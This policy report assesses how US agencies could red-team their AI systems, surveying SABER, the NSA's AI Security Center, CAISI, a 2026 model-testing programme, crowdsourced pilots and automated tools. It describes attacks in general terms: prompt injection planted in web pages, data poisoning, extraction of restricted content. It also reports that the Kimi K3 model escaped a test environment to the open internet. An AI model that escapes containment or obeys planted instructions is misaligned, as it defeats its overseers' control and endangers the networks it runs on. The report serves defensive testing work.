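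Records of past findings are most useful when agencies use the same components. Horvitz and colleagues advise each organisation to keep an accurate inventory of components from outside suppliers and a plan for responding to new vulnerabilities. Without such inventories, the agency that found the weakness in its vendor's language model wouldn't know whom to warn. Agencies may come to share more components, because the fiscal 2026 act also requires an intelligence official to identify reusable AI systems and promote sharing them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). That could increase the number of agencies protected by each finding or harmed by each missed weakness.

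The defence department may also get a formal channel for such warnings, because the House Armed Services Committee's draft provisions for fiscal 2027 include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

A record of many systems' weaknesses would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, which could steal in a day what dozens of testers took years to find. Because many AI weaknesses have no known fix, a stolen record could stay useful for much longer than a stolen list of ordinary software flaws.

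Splitting the record could reduce the risk. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a general class and each specific version of it as a separate vulnerability. The whole community could read about the general class, such as the fact that text planted in a web page can steer a chatbot that summarises it, along with advice on limiting the damage. Only the agency that owns the chatbot, and perhaps two or three people at the centre, would see the exact text that worked and how often it succeeded. However, testers might miss a connection between two agencies' findings because none of them would be allowed to read both.

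Agencies could also delete details they no longer need. Organizations that host the cyber red teams already have to destroy technical records that list a team's internet addresses after an exercise. AI red teams would have to keep more, because they need the original attack to check whether a weakness has returned after the vendor upgrades its model.

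## Which shared AI testing bodies exist today?

Several US government bodies test AI for more than one agency, but there is no public sign of a standing red team that agencies can ask to attack the systems they use. SABER, a defence department research programme, is building a red team for battlefield systems, but only for about two years. The NSA's AI Security Center has a suitable mix of staff but publishes very little about what it has tested. CAISI and a testing programme that began in 2026 examine developers' models rather than the systems agencies use.

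| Body | Started | What it tests | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA AI Security Center | Late 2023 | AI in national security systems and the defence industry | Articles and advice, but apparently no test results |
| CAISI | 2023, under another name | Developers' models | Some evaluations, including several of Chinese models |
| TRAINS taskforce | November 2024 | Developers' models | Apparently none |
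| SABER | March 2025 | Military ground vehicles and drones that use AI | None yet |
| 2026 model-testing programme | June 2026 | The hacking ability of developers' models | None, and the tests are classified |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Developers' models | Yes, including a joint assessment with CAISI |

### SABER, a trial red team for the battlefield

DARPA, the defence department's agency for advanced research, announced the SABER programme in March 2025. Its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, wants it to produce a model red team that the rest of the department can copy. He saw no well-developed way to check AI systems already in military use for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with the kind of access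 that the National Academies committee thought an enemy would lack. An enemy would also have to cope with bad weather and moving targets.

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, divides AI testing work among three groups. Companies and other researchers develop attack tools, and one combines the tools into a single kit. Existing research projects lend their vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include people from national laboratories and federally funded research centres, then plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects.

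No bidder needs every skill. When one asked whether a team that knew only offensive cyber techniques could compete, DARPA replied that it "would definitely be competitive", because the programme would combine the winners into one red team, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA has therefore avoided searching for the very rare people who have every skill.

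The programme includes two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The team attacks with existing tools in the first month to set a baseline, then with the new tools in the third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA judges each attack by its effect, its cost and the time it takes. A cheap attack that takes ten minutes to set up and slows a vehicle by a fifth might worry a commander more than one that stops the vehicle but takes a month to prepare.

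The team starts without passwords or copies of the models and has to get the access it needs, as an enemy would. This makes the exercises much more realistic than most published research. They are less realistic in one way, because the team may break into a vehicle's computer to alter its AI but not to seize the steering directly. DARPA set this rule because it wants to measure the weaknesses that AI adds. A vehicle could therefore do well in SABER and still be easy to hijack.

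Improvement over the nine months will also be hard to interpret. By the last experiment, the red team will have had eight months to learn how the vehicle behaves, so it might do better even with its original tools. A shared team that spent six weeks on each new system would not have that much time to learn. The first month's baseline may therefore be a better guide than the final score to what a shared team could achieve on arrival.

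DARPA awarded the first known contracts in February 2026, about nine months after its May 2025 deadline for proposals. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million the same month, according to the award notice in BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that it shares with a specialist in autonomous systems. The three contracts total $12.6 million. DARPA may have awarded others, and it is unclear which company is combining the tools.

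No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian described a four-month planning stage before the first exercise. If the programme's 24 months began with the February contracts, that exercise started around June 2026 and will last until about March 2027, and the whole programme will finish in early 2028.

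Nobody has publicly committed to keeping the red team together after that. In the final stage, SABER's staff will write up their methods and lessons for others to use. SIGNAL Media lists several partners that could take them over, including Cyber Command, the NSA and DOT&E, the operational test office. DOT&E would be a natural choice because SABER is meant to improve operational testing, but Hegseth cut most of its authorised civilian posts two months after DARPA announced the programme. Without an owner that pays for maintenance, the toolkit could be neglected, as other research code has been.

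SABER also covers only part of the need. DARPA's *SABER* describes its targets as ground and air systems that the department could field within one to three years. The programme concentrates on AI that interprets sensor data and leaves out AI that generates text. Bastian justifies this focus by saying that industry already red-teams language models but pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield equipment. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it doesn't help the fictional agency with the chatbot.

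### The NSA's AI Security Center

The AI Security Center is a permanent office with much wider responsibilities than SABER has. The NSA's director made it the government's focal point for securing AI in national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, and in the companies that supply the armed forces. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the NSA created in 2020 to work with outside organisations.

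The centre's staff would suit an AI red team well. The Next Wave describes a mixture of AI researchers, data scientists, network specialists and threat analysts, some from the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and others on loan from its research directorate. National laboratories and research centres provide more people. The staff can also draw on the NSA's foreign intelligence, so the centre's analysts may sometimes know which attacks a rival state is preparing, while most red teams have to guess.

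It is much harder to find out what the NSA centre's staff have tested. About a year after the centre opened, they wrote that it was ready to work with outside experts and to analyse AI systems in its own laboratory, but they illustrated this work only with an invented case. There appears to be no public figure for the centre's staff or budget, and no public list of the systems it has examined. The NSA has good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether a programme manager who asks the centre for help will get a team of testers or a document about good practice.

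The centre took on more work in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum directed several national security officials, including the NSA's director acting through the centre, to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. This help could involve joint testing and technical support. Agencies will benefit if their suppliers are harder to attack, but the centre may have to take specialists away from the agencies' own systems to provide it.

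### CAISI and the interagency taskforce

CAISI has published more of its results than the NSA's centre has, although it became less free to do so in 2026. The Biden administration set it up within NIST by executive action in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign, in August 2024.

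By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Few outsiders can judge the quality of this work because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd cites CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026 (Budd, 2026). He credits CAISI with revealing significant security vulnerabilities in the models and so helping businesses avoid unsafe products. A government official choosing a model could also use such a report without employing any testers.

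Budd wrote because of press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Cairncross was also one of the letter's two recipients. Budd asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish as much as possible.

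The halt was not complete. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna quoted that finding in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026), but he also cited reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

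CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Khanna writes that the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took charge in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST became acting head. Developers lend CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they may be less willing to if they don't know who will run it next month or what that person will be allowed to do with the results.

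The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI's predecessor launched in November 2024, came closer to the Commission's idea of sharing specialists. Its first members were from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to lend one another specialists and test models together for dangers in fields such as nuclear security, biology and cyberattack. A nuclear weapons laboratory could have supplied physicists whom the Commerce Department had no other reason to employ.

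TRAINS does not appear to have published any results, and the executive order that reorganised model testing in June 2026 does not mention it. The taskforce may have lapsed, or its members may still be working together in private. Either way, it provides no public evidence on whether agencies release their specialists when another agency needs them, which is the most important question for a federation.

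### The model-testing programme of 2026

The government started a new programme in 2026 because some models had become very good at hacking. In April, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release for this reason. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had access to the model but CISA did not. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing.

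President Trump largely decided the matter in favour of the security agencies on 2 June. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the programme. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consultative role.

Under the order, officials first measure a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. The NSA's director, after consulting CISA and others, then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can also choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and power companies have time to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft of the order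 had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo. The fictional red team spent more than 30 days on one chatbot, though running benchmarks takes much less time than a red-teaming engagement.

The order rules out compulsory licensing. Developers can refuse to hand over a model early, but the NSA can still assess it (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that decides their status. Secrecy helps stop developers from training a model to do well or badly on the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in it.

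The participants are not publicly known. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August, "We want access to all the models", but he named no companies that had agreed. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September.

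The White House has also told developers that the programme will leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a significant gap for defence and intelligence agencies, which have a strong reason to choose open-weight models when they want to run one on an isolated network without depending on the developer. Testers can still examine these models after release, as CAISI and the British institute did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers have them too.

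The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear. The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which could help in time. Until those recruits arrive, the NSA will presumably have to staff the work with its current employees, perhaps including those at the AI Security Center.

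Testers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to testing. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily could not use Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. The administration later lifted the restrictions. An agency with a red-team engagement scheduled for those weeks would have had to postpone it.

The programme's legal basis is weak because a later president could revoke the order. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that rigorous and predictable evaluation of advanced models requires a framework in law. On 29 September, the White House instead announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference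 for working with the companies over regulating them.

This programme would not replace a red team even if it were complete and well funded, because a model that is very bad at breaking into computers might still follow an instruction planted in a web page.

### Units in the services and intelligence agencies

There is little public evidence of a dedicated AI red team in the US Army, Navy or Air Force. The Air Force had none when DeHenre asked in 2021. In its call for proposals for SABER, DARPA found no suitable tools or established methods for such a team to use, which suggests that little had changed by 2025, at least for battlefield systems. The services may have small or classified groups that do the work under another name.

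The National Reconnaissance Office, the intelligence agency that operates US spy satellites, has set up a group of specialised processors to test the AI models it uses for tasks such as directing satellites and combining their data. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) calls it the Ultra Dense Environment. Unlike CAISI, the office tests models for the jobs they will do. But its stated purpose is to check that the models work, and there is no indication that anyone uses the equipment to attack them.

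The NSA has also tried using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. In that case the cyber red team is using the AI as a tool, not testing it.

The CDAO contributes tools rather than a permanent red team. It has developed free software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, that can simulate attacks and is mainly for models that interpret images. It has also run a pilot with crowdsourced testers. Both are useful, but a project still needs someone who can adapt the tools to its system and interpret the results.

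The department's use of AI is growing fast. The CDAO reports that GenAI.mil, its service for giving staff access to generative AI, reached a million users in 2026. It also says its scheme with US Special Operations Command takes new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. A six-week engagement would take nearly half that time, and one of SABER's exercises lasts three times as long as the whole process. A shared red team would have to work much faster than SABER to influence such projects before troops received the equipment.

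### What the UK's AI Security Institute shows

Britain has shown that a government can build a large AI testing team within a few years. It founded the AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then the institute was growing toward more than 100 technical staff, including people from leading AI companies.

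Flexible pay helped the institute recruit. Most offers in its 2025 job advertisements were between £65,000 and £145,000, or very roughly $85,000 to $190,000. Each combined a civil service salary with a technical allowance, so the institute could pay specialists far more than other officials of the same grade without changing everyone's pay scale. The top of the range is close to what the US Tech Force pays, but well below what the best-known AI companies offer senior researchers. People must therefore have had other reasons to join, probably including early access to powerful models, expert colleagues and the chance to publish.

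The institute could also hire from a wider pool than the War Force in the United States, which accepts only US citizens. British civil service rules open many posts to Commonwealth citizens and some other foreign nationals.

An intelligence agency could copy the British institute's pay allowance more easily than the rest of its approach. The agency's red-teamers would need higher clearances, would often work on older systems than the institute's staff, and could seldom publish anything. The British example is therefore good evidence that CAISI could grow with US government support, but weaker evidence that the NSA or the Air Force could hire 100 people to attack classified systems.

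The institute's experience also shows how much work it takes to keep tests useful. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range the institute had built. Once the best models can complete a test, it no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, and somebody has to build a harder one. So a shared testing body needs people who spend much of their time writing new tests, as well as people to run them.

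It also needs people who can contain a model. Khanna describes how Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August 2026 while another organisation was assessing it. A similar accident on a network holding classified reports could do more harm than the flaw the testers were looking for.

### How near these bodies come to the Commission's idea

SABER has the kind of red-teamers that the Commission wanted agencies to share, and they attack complete systems under realistic conditions. But SABER is an experiment on two kinds of machine, and programme managers elsewhere in the department cannot book its team. The TRAINS taskforce was meant to share experts between departments, though only to test developers' models, and there is no public record that it has shared any.

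The NSA's AI Security Center is probably the closest match. It is permanent, it combines the necessary skills, and its responsibilities cover national security systems in every agency. They would include the fictional chatbot, which runs on an intelligence agency's classified network. The public evidence doesn't show whether the centre sends testers to agencies that ask or mainly gives advice and works with industry. If it sends testers, the government already has much of what the Commission suggested for defence and intelligence; otherwise, it has very little of it.

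Since 2024 the US government has put more visible effort into testing developers' models than into testing the systems that agencies build with them. This is understandable, because one dangerous model can threaten the whole country. Testing developers' models also requires less negotiation, since the testers don't need access to anybody's secret data. So far only SABER has publicly set out to develop a method for testing agencies' systems, the slower work that the Commission wanted to share.

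The quickest way to close the gap may be to combine two existing efforts, SABER and the NSA's AI Security Center. SABER will have a toolkit and written methods by about 2028 but no permanent staff. The center has permanent staff and the authority to work across agencies. The NSA is already one of SABER's partners, so it could take over the toolkit, extend it to language models and accept requests from projects. It would need money for the extra testers and a promise that work on developers' models would not always come first.

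## Can contractors, volunteers or automated tools fill the gap?

Contractors, volunteers and automated tools can fill a good part of the gap. Contractors with clearances can do most of the hands-on testing, as long as they have no stake in the product. Volunteers are good at finding failures that ordinary users would encounter, but an agency can seldom show them a classified system. Automated tools improved quickly in 2025 and 2026 and can do much of the repetitive work of attacking a model. An agency that uses all three still needs a few cleared experts of its own to decide what to attack, recognise which flaws would damage the mission and judge the contractor's work.

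### Contractors and AI companies

According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), AI laboratories employ most of the people who can red-team AI on a large scale. A company can pay its testers more than the federal salary cap allows and move a specialist from client to client instead of leaving them idle between projects. Gillespie and colleagues describe an emerging group of small specialist firms, such as Hidden Layer and Mindgard, that developers without their own red teams may turn to. Agencies could hire the same firms.

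DeHenre accepted contractors only as a stopgap. She thought the defence department had let industry lead on AI in general, and that it should "own" adversarial machine learning as a matter of national security. There is a practical case for this, because when a contract ends, the company keeps the people and much of what they learned. The government can lose a whole team in a week, as it seems to have done when CISA ended its red-team contracts in early 2025.

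The main argument for hiring contractors is that, without them, the department would test very little while it trained its own staff. Under SABER, companies build the tools and a government team uses them, which is close to what DeHenre wanted in the short term.

Her objection is strongest for work that itself reveals secrets, such as listing the ways an agency thinks a rival could blind its satellites. It is much weaker for testing whether a commercial chatbot obeys instructions planted in a web page. A bank would run much the same test, and a firm that has done it for 20 banks would probably do it better than a new military team.

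### When the seller tests its own product

Developers have good reasons to test their own AI. Business customers want chatbots that behave consistently, and the developer's staff know the product better than anyone. But Gillespie and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, warn that in-house testers may have conflicting incentives. These testers may be unable to refuse to red-team a product, and non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly.

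Suppose the intelligence agency had asked the contractor that built the fictional chatbot's search software to red-team it. The contractor's engineers know the code, so they would probably have found the fault with clearance markings quickly, and they could have fixed it in a day without embarrassment. But the weakness to planted text has no complete fix, and the company might have lost the contract by reporting it. The agency would therefore have learned less about this flaw, even though it was the more important one to know about.

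Hiring a separate firm helps only if the agency chooses and pays it. A firm that the vendor pays, or that hopes to work for the vendor next year, has a milder version of the vendor's own conflict of interest. A firm that also sells repairs has the opposite incentive, because it earns more if the system looks worse than it is. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE's have no product to sell, but they may hesitate to embarrass the agency that funds them.

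Outside testers also need access to the system. In advice to the US standards agency NIST, IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended giving them enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job. Even established researchers may not get access. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that they asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models alone. A government agency has more leverage than a university because it can make access for independent testers a condition of buying the product.

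Classification limits how much contractors can add. A company's testers need the same clearances as the government's, so it has to recruit from the same small pool of cleared citizens. Higher pay brings in some new people. In the invented example that began with 10,000 machine-learning specialists, one in five accepted the pay and the location, and 12 people met every condition. If a contractor's salaries persuaded two in five, the final figure would be 24, though some of those people would have just left the government for the contractor.

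An agency without its own experts would also struggle to buy this work well. Two firms might each offer a six-week test of the chatbot, though one would only run a free tool and tidy up its output. A programme manager who has never attacked a model may be able to tell the offers apart only by price.

### The military medicine pilot

The defence department's best-documented crowdsourced test of AI took place in its health service. *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (Department of Defense, 2 January 2025) announced that more than 200 people had tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The testers included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that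 organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's health records systems. CDAO, the department's AI office, held an earlier exercise in spring 2024 that offered a financial bounty.

The participants were volunteers. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), CDAO announced the pilot and invited military health system staff who expressed interest. They used fictional patients to act out realistic tasks, such as summarising a patient's record or seeking clinical advice. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias and kept the participants anonymous.

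Unusually for a crowd, the participants knew the mission. A shared red team would struggle to find even one military doctor, but the pilot had many clinicians for a short time, and none had to leave their jobs permanently. They were well placed to notice when a fluent summary was medically wrong. Because the patients were invented, they could also work without exposing anyone's records.

The official result was "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included demographic biases that could affect military healthcare, but would say little more. CDAO has not publicly identified the models. The announcement includes neither a breakdown of the findings by seriousness nor the number that had been confirmed.

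The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Either would be more useful to a shared red team than the original count. There is little public sign of either, though the department may be using both internally. CDAO's *AI Assurance* web page contains only the words "Coming Soon".

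### The public exercise of 2024

Humane Intelligence also worked with NIST on an online exercise in September and October 2024, as part of a pilot for the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise the exercise, report that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers particularly invited people from different professions, including lawyers, ethicists and software engineers as well as AI researchers.

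The volunteers tried to make AI applications break their rules by getting one to reveal the plots of television programmes, another to recommend food that violated a user's dietary needs, and a third to state false travel information with confidence. NIST (2025) explained in its instructions that these tasks stood in for more serious risks. The television plots, for example, represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. An application could also fail by withholding information it was supposed to share.

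An intelligence agency could borrow this idea by filling an unclassified copy of the fictional chatbot with plot summaries, marking some as restricted, and inviting the public to extract the restricted ones. If volunteers without clearances succeeded, their method might also work on classified reports. The agency would learn much less about whether the chatbot misleads analysts, because the volunteers wouldn't know what a good intelligence summary looks like.

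The pilot as a whole covered seven applications from five organisations, according to NIST's official account by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Besides the red-teamers, it used fixed sets of questions and ordinary users who were not trying to break anything. Assessors then read 508 of the resulting conversations and made 964 judgements about risk, because more than one person could assess a conversation. They found a broken rule in 185 of those judgements and none in 445, and could not tell in 111. They skipped that question in the other 223 because of their answer to an earlier one.

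These figures combine the three kinds of testing, so they don't show how often the red-teamers succeeded. But recognising a success can be hard. When assessors reached the question, they were unable to decide in about one in seven cases, even though the rules concerned television plots and recipes. Deciding whether an intelligence summary is misleading would be harder.

The red-teamers did not always expose the most risk. NIST published example scores for three applications on a scale of 0 to 10, where higher scores mean greater risk. A television application scored 3.55 with red-teamers and 4.29 with ordinary users, and a meal planner scored 3.39 with red-teamers and 6.30 with the fixed questions. Three examples are too few to generalise from, and the scores combine several kinds of judgement, but they are a reason to run cheap tests before asking a crowd to attack a system.

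A second, more intensive exercise followed at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in late October. Kennedy and colleagues write that the red-teamers came from the 30 highest scorers in the online round. In two teams, they attacked products volunteered by four companies and assessed whether NIST's published list of AI risks was a useful guide for testers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 researchers attended and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. The attendance figure may include people from outside the online round. Some categories in NIST's list were apparently too vague to use.

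NIST published its account of the wider ARIA pilot in November 2025, but not the report on the Arlington exercise. According to The Decoder, sources told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. Company representatives attended the event and could act on what they saw, but other agencies that used similar products had no report to read.

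Singapore's government made more visible use of a similar exercise. Its media regulator worked with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 to test language models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results supplied data for new benchmarks and that the government was following up on the weak areas the exercise identified. Bias in commercial models is easier to publish on than flaws in military systems, so a defence agency might not be able to be as open.

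### What a count of findings proves

A count such as 800 or 139 shows that testers found problems worth recording, but not, by itself, that a system is unsafe or that one exercise was better than another. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) dropped the word "potential" from the department's announcement, which made the result sound much firmer than it was.

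Duplicate reports are one reason for caution, because they can inflate the number of findings. Suppose 40 volunteers test the fictional chatbot and each reports that it left "unconfirmed" out of a different summary. The organisers could announce 40 findings, although one change to the display would fix them all. The cleared team's three findings would look minor by comparison, even though one is a flaw that lets analysts read attachments above their clearance.

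The number of successful attacks also depends on the instructions organisers give participants. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which an AI attacker received differently worded instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. When the instructions included examples, 21.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4 per cent when they didn't.

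The comparison involving examples is less reliable than the one between kinds of harm, because the researchers took their instructions from five real exercises that also differed in other ways. They also didn't test whether human volunteers respond to wording as an AI attacker does. But people probably don't ignore their instructions. Volunteers asked to look for demographic bias will find more of it than volunteers asked to look for leaked records, and a low count of one kind of harm may only mean that nobody was asked to look for it.

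Counts of successful attacks are more informative when the organisers also publish the number that failed. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored a contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents by planting text in material the agents read, the same weakness that troubled the fictional agency. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants submitted 67,634 attacks on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attacks, or about one in eight, succeeded. A government team of five could not have made that many attempts by hand. The models dated from 2025, and the organisers turned off most models' ability to reason before answering, so current systems may resist more attacks.

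Somebody has to check what a crowd reports. At half an hour each, checking 800 findings would take one expert 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In the medical pilot, that expert would need to understand both medicine and language models. A crowd can therefore increase demand for scarce specialists, at least until they have sorted the results.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, asks whether public red-teaming exercises treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. The question is also a practical one for agencies, because volunteers who gave up a weekend for an interesting challenge may not come back four months later to repeat the same attacks on an upgraded model.

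### Automated tools compared with people

Automated tools now match or beat people on many narrow red-teaming tasks, and usually cost much less. The largest comparison is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). Between February 2024 and March 2025, the 1,674 people it studied made 214,271 attempts to solve 30 puzzles that involved attacking language models. People who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand.

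The researchers work for Dreadnode, a company that develops AI red-teaming tools and ran the puzzle website, so it benefits if customers believe in automation. They acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Participants chose their own methods and tended to automate the harder puzzles, which the researchers think may have exaggerated automation's advantage on those puzzles. Someone able to write an attack program is also probably a better tester already. The researchers also had to guess from behaviour which sessions were automated, and the two AI models that helped them gave very different counts, 580 and 881.

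Successful solutions came faster by hand, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes with automation, partly because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in a minute. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people look for promising ideas and then let software try the variations. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites research in which the most capable AI attackers did as well as experienced human red-teamers. It adds that each finds attacks the other tends to miss, which is a good reason to use both.

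Studies of ordinary hacking are also relevant, because much of an AI red team's work concerns the software around the model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and seven AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents were good at searching systematically and pursuing several leads at once, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with software that requires pointing and clicking.

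*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports an even larger cost difference. An AI agent attempted 54 hacking challenges for $109 in computing fees, while the equivalent human labour would have cost $17,218. The agent matched or exceeded the experts' speed, but not their strategic reasoning. These challenges have a known answer and a target that is already set up, so they leave out the weeks a real team spends negotiating access and deciding what matters.

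Newer tools also do much of the preparation. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses and runs the attacks, grades the results and drafts a report. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout, a 2025 model, about 85 per cent of its attacks succeeded without a person writing any code. The agent is another Dreadnode product, and a trial on one older model cannot show how well it would work against a well-defended system. But if it works nearly as well elsewhere, cyber specialists moving into AI would no longer need to repair and connect poorly maintained research tools, which is one of the obstacles they face.

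All these comparisons of AI with people used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at hacking, as the British institute found with its hardest cyber range. Some weaknesses researchers saw in 2025, such as trouble with graphical software, may have shrunk or disappeared. An agency deciding how many testers to hire should therefore repeat the comparison on its own systems every few months.

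The same progress makes it harder to find human talent through contests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes an online hacking contest that allowed limited use of AI and afterwards banned about a hundred teams for breaking the rules. If NIST again chose a team from the highest scorers in an open online round, it might select the people with the best software. That would be fine if the goal were to find flaws, but less suitable for choosing someone to work alone on an isolated network. The timed tests that the Pentagon wants to use in recruitment would face the same problem unless supervisors watched the candidates.

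### Whether automation wears away expertise

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should make testers more expert, and that relying on it too heavily can take away their control over the work. It compares red-teaming with content moderation, in which people remove harmful posts from social media. Companies automated moderation to save money and process more posts, but some of the software flagged harmless material, which gave moderators extra work and distracted them from harmful posts.

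The comparison with content moderation fits the false alarms that Lin and colleagues found and the hours an expert would need to check 800 reports. It fits less well in other ways, because moderators judge a steady stream of similar posts while a red team looks for a few new flaws, and a tool that finds a real one saves work. Zhang and colleagues also offer only an argument and some experience from related research, and they don't measure whether red-teamers lose skill.

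Their concern about skill is still serious for government. A junior tester learns how models fail by trying hundreds of simple attacks and watching what happens. If software makes all those attempts, the agency gets results sooner, but in five years it may have nobody who can tell when the software has missed something. Zhang and colleagues suggest using automation for training and for producing variations on attacks that an expert wrote. An agency could also ask junior staff to attack a system by hand for a few days before they see the tool's results.

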